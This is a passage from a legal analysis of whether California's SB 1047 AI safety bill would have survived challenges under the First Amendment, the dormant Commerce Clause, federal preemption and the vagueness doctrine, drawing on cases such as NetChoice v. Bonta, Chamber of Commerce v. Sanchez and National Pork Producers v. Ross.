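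Scientific disputes can make a disclosure controversial too. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order barring California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had classified the chemical as a probable carcinogen, but most regulators disagreed.

When *Zauderer* does not apply, the choice between intermediate and strict scrutiny depends largely on whether the required statement is commercial speech.

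### *NetChoice v. Bonta*: reports on risks to children

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 applied to online businesses that children were likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to write a report covering eight factors, including whether the service's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content and whether its algorithms could harm them. The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce those risks before children gained access. The Attorney General could demand copies, but the reports remained confidential.

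NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the law. On August 16, 2024, Judge Milan Smith held for a Ninth Circuit panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that the report requirement probably violated the First Amendment on its face.

The state argued that the reports were incidental to its rules on children's data. Smith replied that the provision's main effect was to make companies give opinions about potential harm, and that a state cannot protect such a provision by putting it in the same law as rules about conduct. The reports' confidentiality made no difference, because the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to disclosures made only to the government.

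Smith also found that the law deputized businesses as censors. A company could not estimate a child's exposure to harmful material without first deciding what was harmful. The state's own example was a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more content about them. The company would have to decide whether the extra content was harmful to the student.

The panel applied strict scrutiny, as National Law Review's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US?* (2024) noted. The requirement failed because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters and teaching parents to use them. The panel upheld the injunction against the reports and the provisions inseparable from them. It lifted the injunction against the rest of the law and sent the case back because nobody had yet analyzed the other provisions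 as a facial challenge requires.

Goldman's broad reading of this decision is open to doubt. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), by EPIC, a privacy group that had defended the law, ties the ruling to the requirement that companies evaluate harmful content. The opinion supports that narrower reading. Smith accepted that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might not be a problem, and he contrasted the law's reports with a privacy rule requiring large companies to disclose how many requests they receive to delete personal data.

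### *X Corp. v. Bonta*: reports on content moderation

The same three judges decided the second case on September 4, again in an opinion by Smith. It concerned AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year. Each company had to say whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to explain how it enforced its rules and report how many posts it had flagged or removed. The state would publish the reports.

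Elon Musk's X Corp. sued to block the law. The trial judge refused, applying *Zauderer* because he saw the reports as factual accounts of a company's existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that making a company describe its policies in the state's categories also made it reveal its opinion on what counts as hate speech or disinformation. The court concluded that the reports were not commercial speech because those opinions did not propose a sale or describe the terms of one.

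According to a legislative committee's summary quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025), the court held that the reporting provisions compelled "non-commercial, content-based speech" and so had to pass strict scrutiny. They failed because California could have required less, for instance by making companies disclose whether they moderated a category but not how they defined it. The court ordered a preliminary injunction against those provisions and left the trial judge to decide whether the rest of AB 587 could stand without them. California gave up the provisions in a settlement in February 2025.

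Gibson Dunn called the provisions in both cases similar to SB 1047's assessments and said that the court had found them facially unconstitutional. This was slightly too strong, because both rulings were preliminary and AB 587 covered companies' policies on speech, not the risks of a product. Still, the legislative committee called *X Corp.* "particularly instructive" when it reviewed a chatbot bill in 2025.

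### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Ninth Circuit has since been more receptive to laws that require companies to disclose plain facts. In August 2025, it reversed a trial judge's ruling for the drug industry in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a challenge to an Oregon law that made drug companies report information on their prices. The panel held that economic information about specific products on the market is commercial speech, and left open whether the lenient *Zauderer* test also applied.

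A more useful precedent for SB 1047 is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, which concerned two California climate laws from 2023. SB 253 required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 required those with more than $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) records that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 253.

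The divided panel drew its lines according to what a company had to say:

- **A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys.** The panel held that these were commercial speech and probably passed intermediate scrutiny. It compared the figures to product warnings for investors and noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), it credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.
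- **Emissions by suppliers, customers and others.** The panel held that a company's statements about other people's conduct were too remote from its own operations to be commercial speech, and that this requirement probably failed strict scrutiny.
- **Climate-related financial risks.** These reports probably failed strict scrutiny too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel distinguished records of past emissions from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and from judgments about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. The panel thought that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

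*Sanchez* is also only a preliminary ruling, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change it.

#### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The same court is now considering a law about AI developers. AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including where the datasets came from, how large they are and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

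Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In its request for an injunction, which Law360 covered in *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company argued that the law compelled speech based on content and viewpoint and could not pass strict scrutiny. It also claimed that the law was vague and took its property without compensation.

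Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries were likely commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. California's lawyers say the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare AI systems and spot possible biases. Judge Danielle Forrest asked them where the state's power to demand information would end.

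*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court had not ruled by November 28. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law against xAI while the case continues, but the panel's choice of legal test could matter much more widely. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, describes its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The brief urges a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other transparency laws. Those laws would include SB 53, which imposes a duty to publish a frontier AI framework.

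### Which of SB 1047's documents were vulnerable?

The incident reports would have been the easiest to defend. If someone steals a model's weights, the theft is a fact about the developer's own operations, much like a company's emissions or a drug's price. A challenger could object that "commercial speech" is an awkward label for a report sent to the Attorney General rather than to customers. But the Oregon drug companies also reported to a state agency, and governments have long required businesses to report accidents.

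The audit reports were nearly as safe from a compelled-speech challenge, as long as they covered only whether a developer had followed its protocol and the law. Public companies already publish audited accounts.

The protocol would have been a closer case. It would have described the developer's own product and plans, and customers could have used it to compare companies, as California says they can with the training-data summaries. However, a developer that considered AI catastrophes science fiction would have had to publish a plan for preventing them. It could have cited *X Corp.* to argue that the state was making it discuss its product in terms it rejected. The comparison is imperfect, since AB 587's categories were political and SB 1047 defined critical harm largely by deaths and the dollar value of damage. The developer could also have said in its protocol that it thought the risk was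 tiny.

#### Is a forecast of catastrophe a fact or an opinion?

The risk assessment and the statement of compliance were the most exposed to a compelled speech objection, because they required predictions. In the previous section's hypothetical, a company's biologists found that its model gave useful help with making a pathogen more dangerous. The company could report as a fact that the model had answered a certain share of the biologists' questions correctly. But the bill also required it to assess what harm might follow, which meant estimating whether an amateur could finish the work, how many people might die, and how likely its safeguards were to fail. Careful experts might disagree about all of these estimates.

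In a challenge today, the company would rely on *Sanchez*, where the panel distinguished predictive judgments about an uncertain future from records of the past. It would add that people disagreed in 2024 about whether catastrophic AI risk was real, just as they disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. California could not simply answer that the company was free to report a low risk, because the businesses in *NetChoice* and *Sanchez* were also free to reach their own conclusions and the state still lost.

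A better argument for California would be that SB 1047 called for a different kind of prediction than SB 261. SB 261 required companies to predict how politicians, courts and the public would respond to climate change. SB 1047 would have required a developer to predict what its own product might physically do, based on tests of that product. Regulators ask aircraft and drug makers for similar predictions, and a court would hesitate to treat every engineering forecast as a protected opinion. The argument would weaken as statements moved from test results toward the overall chance of catastrophe.

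#### A product risk or a speech risk?

The feature that counted most against the law in *NetChoice* was a duty to judge which content is harmful. For some critical harms, SB 1047 clearly imposed no such duty. A model could attack a power grid on its own without communicating with anyone, so a report on that danger is about a product.

The biological example is less clear because the danger is in what the model writes. The company could argue that California was making it review the model's answers for dangerous content and install safeguards to suppress that content. The state would reply that it was asking whether the answers work, which biologists can test, rather than whether people should read them. This distinction seems sound, and it fits Smith's remark about other kinds of risk. If a court decided that chatbot answers are not protected speech, the censorship argument would largely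 disappear, but the company could still object to being made to write down its own predictions.

#### What would a court probably have done?

Most of the documents would probably have survived intermediate scrutiny. California's interest in preventing mass casualties is more urgent than investors' interest in emissions data. But in *Sanchez*, the state was helped by research measuring what happened to emissions after companies began reporting them. No one had comparable data on whether safety statements make AI catastrophes less likely.

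The required predictions would have been at serious risk of failing strict scrutiny. The company could have suggested that California test models itself, or enforce the duty of reasonable care and let companies decide what to write. California could have replied that a developer knows far more about an unreleased model than any outsider, so the state could not enforce that duty without the developer's own assessment. This is a stronger defense than the state had for SB 261, because regulators can measure a factory's emissions without asking the owner for a forecast. Even so, a judge might have asked why test results and incident reports were not enough. California would have had more trouble answering that under the spring version of the bill, which required the developer to certify its safety finding under penalty of perjury.

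A company could also have brought a facial challenge to these provisions more easily than to the whole bill. In *NetChoice*, the panel allowed a facial challenge to the reports because every covered business had to answer the same questions, and the same was true of SB 1047's statement of compliance. If the challenge had succeeded, the severability clause would have helped California keep the bill's other duties. But the Attorney General would have had to enforce them without the developer's own account of what could go wrong, and might have learned of a danger only from an incident report or a whistleblower.

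## Could California regulate AI developers in other states?

A developer in Texas or Washington State could also have objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that California had no power to regulate it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024), one of the bill's most active opponents, raised this objection in a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, while the bill was still before the Assembly. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed the letter. The firm had a lot of money at stake, with more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

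### The argument in a16z's letter

Most of the letter was about costs to startups and open-source developers and the complaint that the bill was vague. Its main constitutional claim was that SB 1047 interfered with interstate commerce, for which Ramaswamy gave two reasons.

His first argument was that the bill's burdens were "tremendous" while its benefits to California were "essentially nil." The burdens he had in mind included safety protocols, outside audits and certifications under penalty of perjury. He saw almost no benefit because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, usually after the attack, whereas SB 1047 would have put duties on the company whose model might help the attacker, before anyone was hurt.

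The second reason was that the bill had no "nexus" with California. Nothing in it required a developer to do business in the state or deal with Californians. Ramaswamy cited the principle that a state can legislate only for its own territory and a presumption that state statutes do not apply outside the state.

Ramaswamy then wrote that the bill would not regulate developers outside California, so companies could avoid its burdens by moving away. If that was right, his objection to extraterritorial regulation failed. His burden argument also became weaker, because a law that companies can escape by leaving a state mainly harms that state. He did not present these arguments as alternatives, as lawyers often do.

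### Did the bill require a link to California?

Ramaswamy was right that the bill's text applied outside California, and later amendments did not change that. The bill defined a developer without specifying where it had to train or fine-tune its model. The release ban covered commercial or public use anywhere. The rules for computing clusters had no geographic limit either, so a Texas data center with only Texan customers would have had to keep records for California's Attorney General.

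SB 1047 defined infrastructure as "critical" only if losing it would have a debilitating effect "in the state." The bill put no such limit on the other critical harms, so a biological attack that killed thousands of people in Ohio and nobody in California would have qualified.

Wiener read the bill more narrowly. Nine days after a16z's letter, he told Representative Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) that the duties applied to companies "doing business in California." A company that trained its model elsewhere would be exempt only if it did no business in the state. The final text did not contain this condition. A judge might have read it into the law using the presumption that Ramaswamy cited, but one senator's letter to a member of Congress is weak evidence of what both houses meant.

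California's legislature could have fixed this with a short clause. New York's RAISE Act, a similar safety bill that the state's legislature passed in 2025, covered only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state." The quotation comes from Perault and Ramaswamy's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay that a16z published a year after its letter.

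### Discrimination, extraterritorial reach and *Pike* balancing

Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, told Axios that the ban on discrimination is the core of the dormant Commerce Clause (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025). SB 1047 did not openly discriminate. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that large companies may quietly favor safety laws that hold back out-of-state challengers, but that would be hard to show for SB 1047 because Google, Meta and OpenAI, all Californian companies, opposed it.

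The rule against extraterritorial regulation grew out of cases about prices. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that kept out milk bought from out-of-state farmers below New York's minimum price. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), it struck down a Connecticut law that made beer merchants promise not to charge more there than in neighboring states. The Court also stated in *Healy*, much more broadly, that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders. Lawyers have argued ever since about how much weight to give that statement.

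*Pike* balancing takes its name from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state, although the company could pack them more cheaply elsewhere. The Supreme Court found that the burden was too great for the state's slight interest in local packing, and it set "clearly excessive" as the standard for later cases. Arnold & Porter write that the classic cases concern transport, such as a state requiring trucks passing through to use a particular kind of mudflap.

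### How the justices voted in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*

California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from the offspring of those pigs. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. Two farm groups sued, a trial judge dismissed the case, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four.

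The farm groups first argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce in other states in practice. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five of them, explained that *Baldwin*, *Healy* and a similar liquor case were about protectionism, and that nearly every state law has some effect outside the state.

The justices then split over *Pike*. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) lists who joined each part of the opinions:

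| Justices | Did the farm groups plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Could a court weigh that burden against this law's benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

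Five justices thought the groups had alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could do the weighing. The groups lost because only four justices agreed with them on both questions.

Ramaswamy was right that *Pike* balancing survived. In a footnote to his letter, he counted the same six justices that Justice Brett Kavanaugh counted in his own opinion, according to the ABA Journal. But he left out that the challengers lost. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called a substantial burden a "threshold requirement," in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, meaning that a challenger must allege one before a court will weigh anything. Ramaswamy used the words "substantially burden" but skipped this step and went straight to listing the costs of compliance.

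Four of the justices had not considered costs alone enough. The farm groups said Proposition 12 would raise production costs by 9.2 percent and cost producers as much as $348 million. Gorsuch replied that farmers could change all their barns, set aside some pigs for California, or stop selling there. He said the law harmed their preferred "methods of operation," which the Commerce Clause does not protect. The letter also made the *Pike* test easier for challengers to meet by leaving out the word "clearly," so that any burden "in excess of" the benefits would be unconstitutional.

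Later accounts from the same side also contain mistakes. Perault and Ramaswamy say that a majority found the burden insufficient, and Arnold & Porter describe that part of Gorsuch's opinion as written for the Court, but only four justices supported it. Perault and Ramaswamy also say that Chief Justice John Roberts and the three justices who joined him would have invalidated Proposition 12, but, as the Federalist Society explains, they wanted a lower court to decide whether the groups had stated a valid *Pike* claim.

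The correct count slightly improves a challenger's chances against SB 1047. Five justices were willing to treat large costs that fall mostly on other states as a substantial burden. But one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought that judges could not compare farmers' money with Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and she might have had the same trouble comparing compliance costs with the risk of mass deaths. Without her, a challenger would have needed the vote of Sotomayor or Kagan, which would have required showing something worse than high costs.

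### Rulings on conduct in other states

States still face limits on regulating conduct beyond their borders. The main precedent for California is *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), a decision by an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit. California had required people who resold works of art to pay the artist 5 percent of the price if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. The court struck down the second condition as applied to sales in other states but left the rule for sales within California in place. If a Californian sold a sculpture in New York to a New Yorker, the sale took place outside California even though the seller lived there.

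The Ninth Circuit relied on the broad sentence from *Healy*, which the Supreme Court has since read narrowly. In the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, Denning (2023) concluded that extraterritoriality is no longer a branch of the dormant Commerce Clause, though he thought *Pike* was now stronger. Arnold & Porter consider the question open and cite the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). Minnesota had tried to control what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states for drugs that ended up in Minnesota. The court ruled against the state and held that a challenger need not prove discrimination when a law controls the price of wholly out-of-state sales. The decision helps developers only a little, because SB 1047 did not set prices and Eighth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in California.

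A footnote in *Ross* may matter more. In it, Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, discussed *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices faulted an Illinois law for directly regulating takeover deals between people with no connection to Illinois. He suggested that such a law might exceed a state's territorial authority under the Constitution's structure, whether or not it violated the Commerce Clause. In a separate opinion, Kavanaugh listed other possible constitutional limits on state laws, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause. A judge who agreed with Denning could therefore still rule against California on other grounds.

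Ramaswamy's territorial argument fits that footnote better than it fits *Pike*. He quoted the *Ross* majority for the principle that a state's power stops at its borders, but did not mention that the majority rejected a claim based on out-of-state effects in the same passage.

### Three developers

If a company trained a covered model at a data center near Sacramento, California would be regulating conduct within its own borders. Arnold & Porter accept that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. The company could still challenge the law under *Pike*, which also involved a business operating in the regulating state. But it would probably lose, because Arizona was trying to keep packing work in Arizona, while SB 1047 gave companies no reason to move work into California.

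#### Trained in Texas and offered in California

A second company trains its model in Texas and sells access to Californians. Those sales give California a connection like the one in *Ross*, so the state could probably have blocked the release of a dangerous model to its residents. It could also have pointed to the risk of physical harm in California, such as an attack on a Fresno hospital aided by a model running on a server in Texas. The *Ross* majority treated harmful effects within a state as relevant to how far its laws may reach.

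The company would have a better argument against the duties that applied before training. Proposition 12 changed how farmers in other states built their barns, but only by banning sales in California. SB 1047 would have directly ordered a company in Texas to adopt a protocol and a shutdown capability there, before it had offered the model to anyone. California could have called these duties conditions for later entering its market, but the bill did not make them conditional on entry. The release ban was not limited to California either, so a company that sold a risky model only to Texans would still have violated the text. A court following *Sam Francis* could have solved this by enforcing the ban only for releases in California.

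A *Pike* claim would be harder. Arnold & Porter say the best candidates are laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or splitting its operations, laws whose costs it cannot pass on to customers, and laws that disproportionately affect consumers in other states. The company in this example could block Californian users and charge its subscribers more. It could not split a training run as a farmer splits a herd, because one protocol would cover the whole model. This distinguishes the case from *Ross*, though the company could still train a separate model for the other 49 states.

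#### Trained in Texas and never offered in California

A third company also trains in Texas, but uses the model only in its own offices there. SB 1047 applied to internal use, so read literally, it would have required the company to give California a protocol, an audit and an annual statement. If the company did no other business in California, the state would probably have lost. Its only interest would have been in preventing harm to Californians if the model escaped or someone stole or misused it. That danger could be serious, but the same reasoning would let any state regulate any hazardous factory in the country. A judge would more likely have avoided the constitutional question by reading the bill as Wiener did.

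Even on Wiener's reading, the bill would have covered a model that no Californian could use if the company sold something else in California, such as accounting software, because the company would then have been "doing business" in the state. This resembles *Sam Francis*, where a seller's residence in California did not justify regulating a sale in New York. Arnold & Porter similarly argues that having offices or employees in a state does not justify regulating an AI company's out-of-state work, at least where that work has little effect in the state.

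Releasing weights openly gives a developer its best basis for a *Pike* claim, because the developer cannot practically withdraw from the California market. A company in Texas that posts its weights online has not chosen to serve California, but it cannot keep Californians from obtaining copies. California could borrow Gorsuch's reply to the farmers and argue that giving the weights away is only one way of doing business. It could add that anyone in the state could run the model and that nobody could take it back. Arnold & Porter does not predict who would win such a case.

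### The later papers and the scholars who answered them

By 2025, a16z had a more careful argument than the one in its letter. Ramaswamy and Matt Perault, also of a16z, wrote a new essay about New York's RAISE Act, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and a new California bill on automated decisions, but much of it would apply to SB 1047. They accept that *Ross* narrowed the doctrine, but argue that AI companies lack the choices that pig farmers had. Many chatbots are free, they say, so their makers have no price to raise. They add that a company cannot publish a safety protocol that covers only New York, and that open-source developers cannot leave a state.

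The argument is strongest for open models and weakest on prices. Companies that offer free chatbots also sell subscriptions, and the authors admit that a judge might consider giving a product away a business choice. They focus on small companies, or "Little Tech," but SB 1047's cost thresholds would have excluded most of them. The 2024 letter claimed that early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but part of its evidence was that investors had given some of them that much money.

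Perault and Ramaswamy also say that the RAISE Act adds only paperwork and does not strengthen protection against unsafe AI. But they describe the act as requiring developers to install safeguards against critical harm, and they fear it could block a release. A court would have had the same reason to reject the claim that SB 1047 added only paperwork, since the bill required cybersecurity and banned unreasonably risky releases.

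Arnold & Porter's memorandum also came from an interested party. The firm wrote it for the American Innovators Network, which promoted it in *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*. But the memorandum is cautious. The firm says that a *Pike* claim is unlikely to succeed where companies can block users by location, and that the law is in flux. Its most useful example for SB 1047's opponents is a hypothetical North Dakota law that regulates AI development everywhere out of concern for safety. The firm thinks such a law could be vulnerable, and SB 1047, read literally, was very similar.

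Charlie Bullock gave the most direct reply in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. He calls a16z's argument "legally meritless," at least for the state laws that a leaked draft executive order singled out. He writes that whether a safety law does any good is a policy judgment, and that a federal court is unlikely to replace a legislature's judgment with its own. He also points out that the *Pike* opinion distinguished Arizona's rule from safety legislation, a field in which the Court had long accepted local regulation.

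The point about safety is good, and it would have applied to SB 1047, but Bullock goes too far in places. He says that people who make a16z's argument often ignore the *Ross* majority, which is unfair to Perault and Ramaswamy, who discuss it at length. When he quotes Gorsuch on leaving policy choices to the people's representatives, he relies on a part of the opinion that only three justices joined, and six still think that courts can weigh burdens against benefits.

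The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), a blog essay, focuses on technology instead. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, an early internet case, a judge struck down a New York law on online content because publishers could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else. Companies can now often identify a user's location and adjust their products, as the Supreme Court recognized in 2025 when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. The essay concludes that a company challenging a state AI law must bring evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively costly. This argument answers much of a16z's case about chatbots, but it is less convincing for SB 1047's training duties because knowing where users live does not help a company train a model differently for each state.

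Law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, whose work appears on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, add that the benefits of a state's rules often justify the burdens on outsiders. They argue that courts should step in only when those burdens clearly exceed the benefits to residents. Scholars who want stricter limits on the states also admit that current law gives them little help. Kevin Frazier's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review, calls the constitutional basis for territorial limits unsettled. His later paper for the Cato Institute proposes a separate "obstruction doctrine" built on a 1925 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, apparently because he considers *Pike* inadequate.

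A lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act could have tested part of this question. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* reports that xAI, besides making free speech claims, argued that Colorado was regulating development and deployment that took place entirely in other states. While the case was on hold, Colorado lawmakers advanced a narrower replacement, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, so the court may never rule on the original law.

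### Was AI safety a matter for the federal government?

Some opponents thought California should not regulate the subject at all. Rinehart wrote in September 2024 that if AI models were as dangerous as the bill's supporters claimed, the federal government should regulate them. Wiener had already answered a similar point from Lofgren. He wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data," and that California had stepped in before on data privacy and net neutrality.

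Rinehart's point may be good policy, but it is a constitutional objection only if federal law already governs the matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law can displace, or preempt, a state one. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when Congress has taken over the whole field, as it has with radiation safety at nuclear power plants. The *Harvard Law Review* essay stresses that every form of preemption depends on something Congress has enacted or authorized.

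In 2024 there was no federal statute on catastrophic risks from AI models. President Biden's executive order dealt with the subject, but, as Bullock explains, a president generally cannot preempt state law by order alone. The lack of a federal statute has also limited the Trump administration's later efforts against state AI laws. Under its own terms, SB 1047 would not have applied to the extent that federal law preempted it or its requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. If Congress had later passed its own safety law, that law would have overridden any conflicting parts of SB 1047.

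Rinehart wrote that the bill "likely runs afoul of the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act," but did not explain the second claim in that article. The Stored Communications Act is a 1986 federal privacy law that limits when companies offering communications or computing services to the public may disclose customers' messages and records, especially to the government. A conflict with it would be ordinary preemption, because a state demand would contradict a federal prohibition.

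The most likely conflict was in the rules for computing clusters. A cloud company would have had to record a customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses, and to give the Attorney General "appropriate records" on request. The federal act does not stop a company from collecting this information, but it generally bars the company from giving it to state officials without a subpoena. California could have avoided the problem by issuing subpoenas, or by reading "appropriate records" to mean evidence that the company had made its checks. If it had insisted on customer data without a subpoena, a court would probably have blocked those demands and left the rest of the bill intact.

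## Was the bill too vague to enforce?

Opponents complained throughout 2024 that companies could not tell what SB 1047 required, but few of them made this a constitutional claim. In March, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the certification duties were "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable," which is a complaint about how much the bill demanded rather than how clear it was. A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote that unclear terms would discourage innovation. In the August letter that also raised the Commerce Clause, a16z made the constitutional argument, calling the bill "rife with ambiguities" and warning that vague laws, particularly ones with criminal penalties, may be unconstitutional.

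The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gave the critics some support, calling the bill's language "arguably overly vague." Committee staff accepted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, but were concerned that it appeared in so many definitions that the bill became hard to interpret. They did not suggest that this made the bill unconstitutional. They wanted clearer terms partly so that prosecutors could hold developers to them.

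### When does vagueness make a law invalid?

Under the vagueness rule, a law must be clear enough to give people fair notice of what it prohibits and to guard against arbitrary enforcement. No law is perfectly clear, so courts tolerate some uncertainty, and how much they tolerate depends on the kind of law.

The leading case on vagueness in business regulation is the Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates*, from 1982. An Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." A shop that sold smoking accessories sued before the village had enforced the rule against it, and lost. Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that courts are more lenient with economic regulation because businesses can look up the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. Courts are also more lenient when the penalties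 are civil rather than criminal, and when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. They are stricter with laws that might deter people from using their constitutional rights. Rice calls these categories blunt in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, but they remain the usual starting point.

Most of SB 1047 fell under the more lenient vagueness test because it regulated businesses, its main penalties were civil, and a company that spends more than $100 million on computing can afford lawyers. The stricter test might have applied to two parts. Until August, the bill required officers to sign some statements under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. And if a court had accepted that the required safety statements were compelled speech, it would have wanted more precision about what developers had to write.

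The cases a16z cited all come from areas where courts apply the vagueness test more strictly. *United States v. Davis* was about prison sentences for gun crimes, and *Butcher v. Knudsen* was about who had to register as a political committee. *FCC v. Fox* involved a civil regulator but also broadcast speech, and the broadcasters won because the agency had changed its policy after the programs aired. None of these cases shows that a safety rule for businesses is void because its terms are general.

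#### Why reasonableness standards usually survive

In *Edmund Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to opponents' objection to the word "reasonable." The government had prosecuted officers of a turpentine business under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law, which the Court had recently read to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade. The defendants argued that a crime cannot depend on what a jury finds reasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that a person's fate often "depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. For example, a death may be murder or a lesser crime depending on how dangerous the act that caused it was. The Court reversed the convictions because of errors in the jury instructions, not because the law was vague. Because a reasonableness standard can support a prison sentence, it can normally support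 a lighter penalty such as a fine.

Holmes recognized a limit a year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky*. The Court considered a law that punished companies for combining to sell goods above their "real value," meaning the price in a normal, competitive market. Nobody could observe that price because no such market existed, and Holmes wrote that the law demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess." A developer could have used this case against the parts of SB 1047 that required guesses about things nobody had seen.

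#### Uncertainty that is not unconstitutional

Several complaints about the bill's clarity were really about whether developers could comply with it. The CalChamber coalition said that the early bill put developers in a catch-22, because they had to rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model but could not test a model until they had trained it. The Senate staff replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule those capabilities out, and if it could not, it could still train the model with safeguards. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gave the coalition's objection more credit, describing the requirement to assess a model that did not yet exist as confusing. If the coalition was right, the rule was badly designed because developers could not follow it, but it was not necessarily vague.

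A sentence with two possible meanings is not void either, because courts routinely choose between them. The Assembly staff found one such sentence in the bill, which required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting a dictionary, the staff worried that this might only require developers to try their best not to release the model, and proposed a plain prohibition instead.

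New laws also create uncertainty until courts apply them. a16z accepted that litigation could clarify the bill over time, but argued that developers would hold back in the meantime, during the years that mattered most for AI. That is a reasonable argument for better drafting, but if it made the bill unconstitutional, it would do the same to almost any new law about a new technology.

### Reasonable assurance and unreasonable risk

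By the summer, a developer's safety and security protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill's only definition was that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." a16z complained that this definition covered only what the phrase did not mean.

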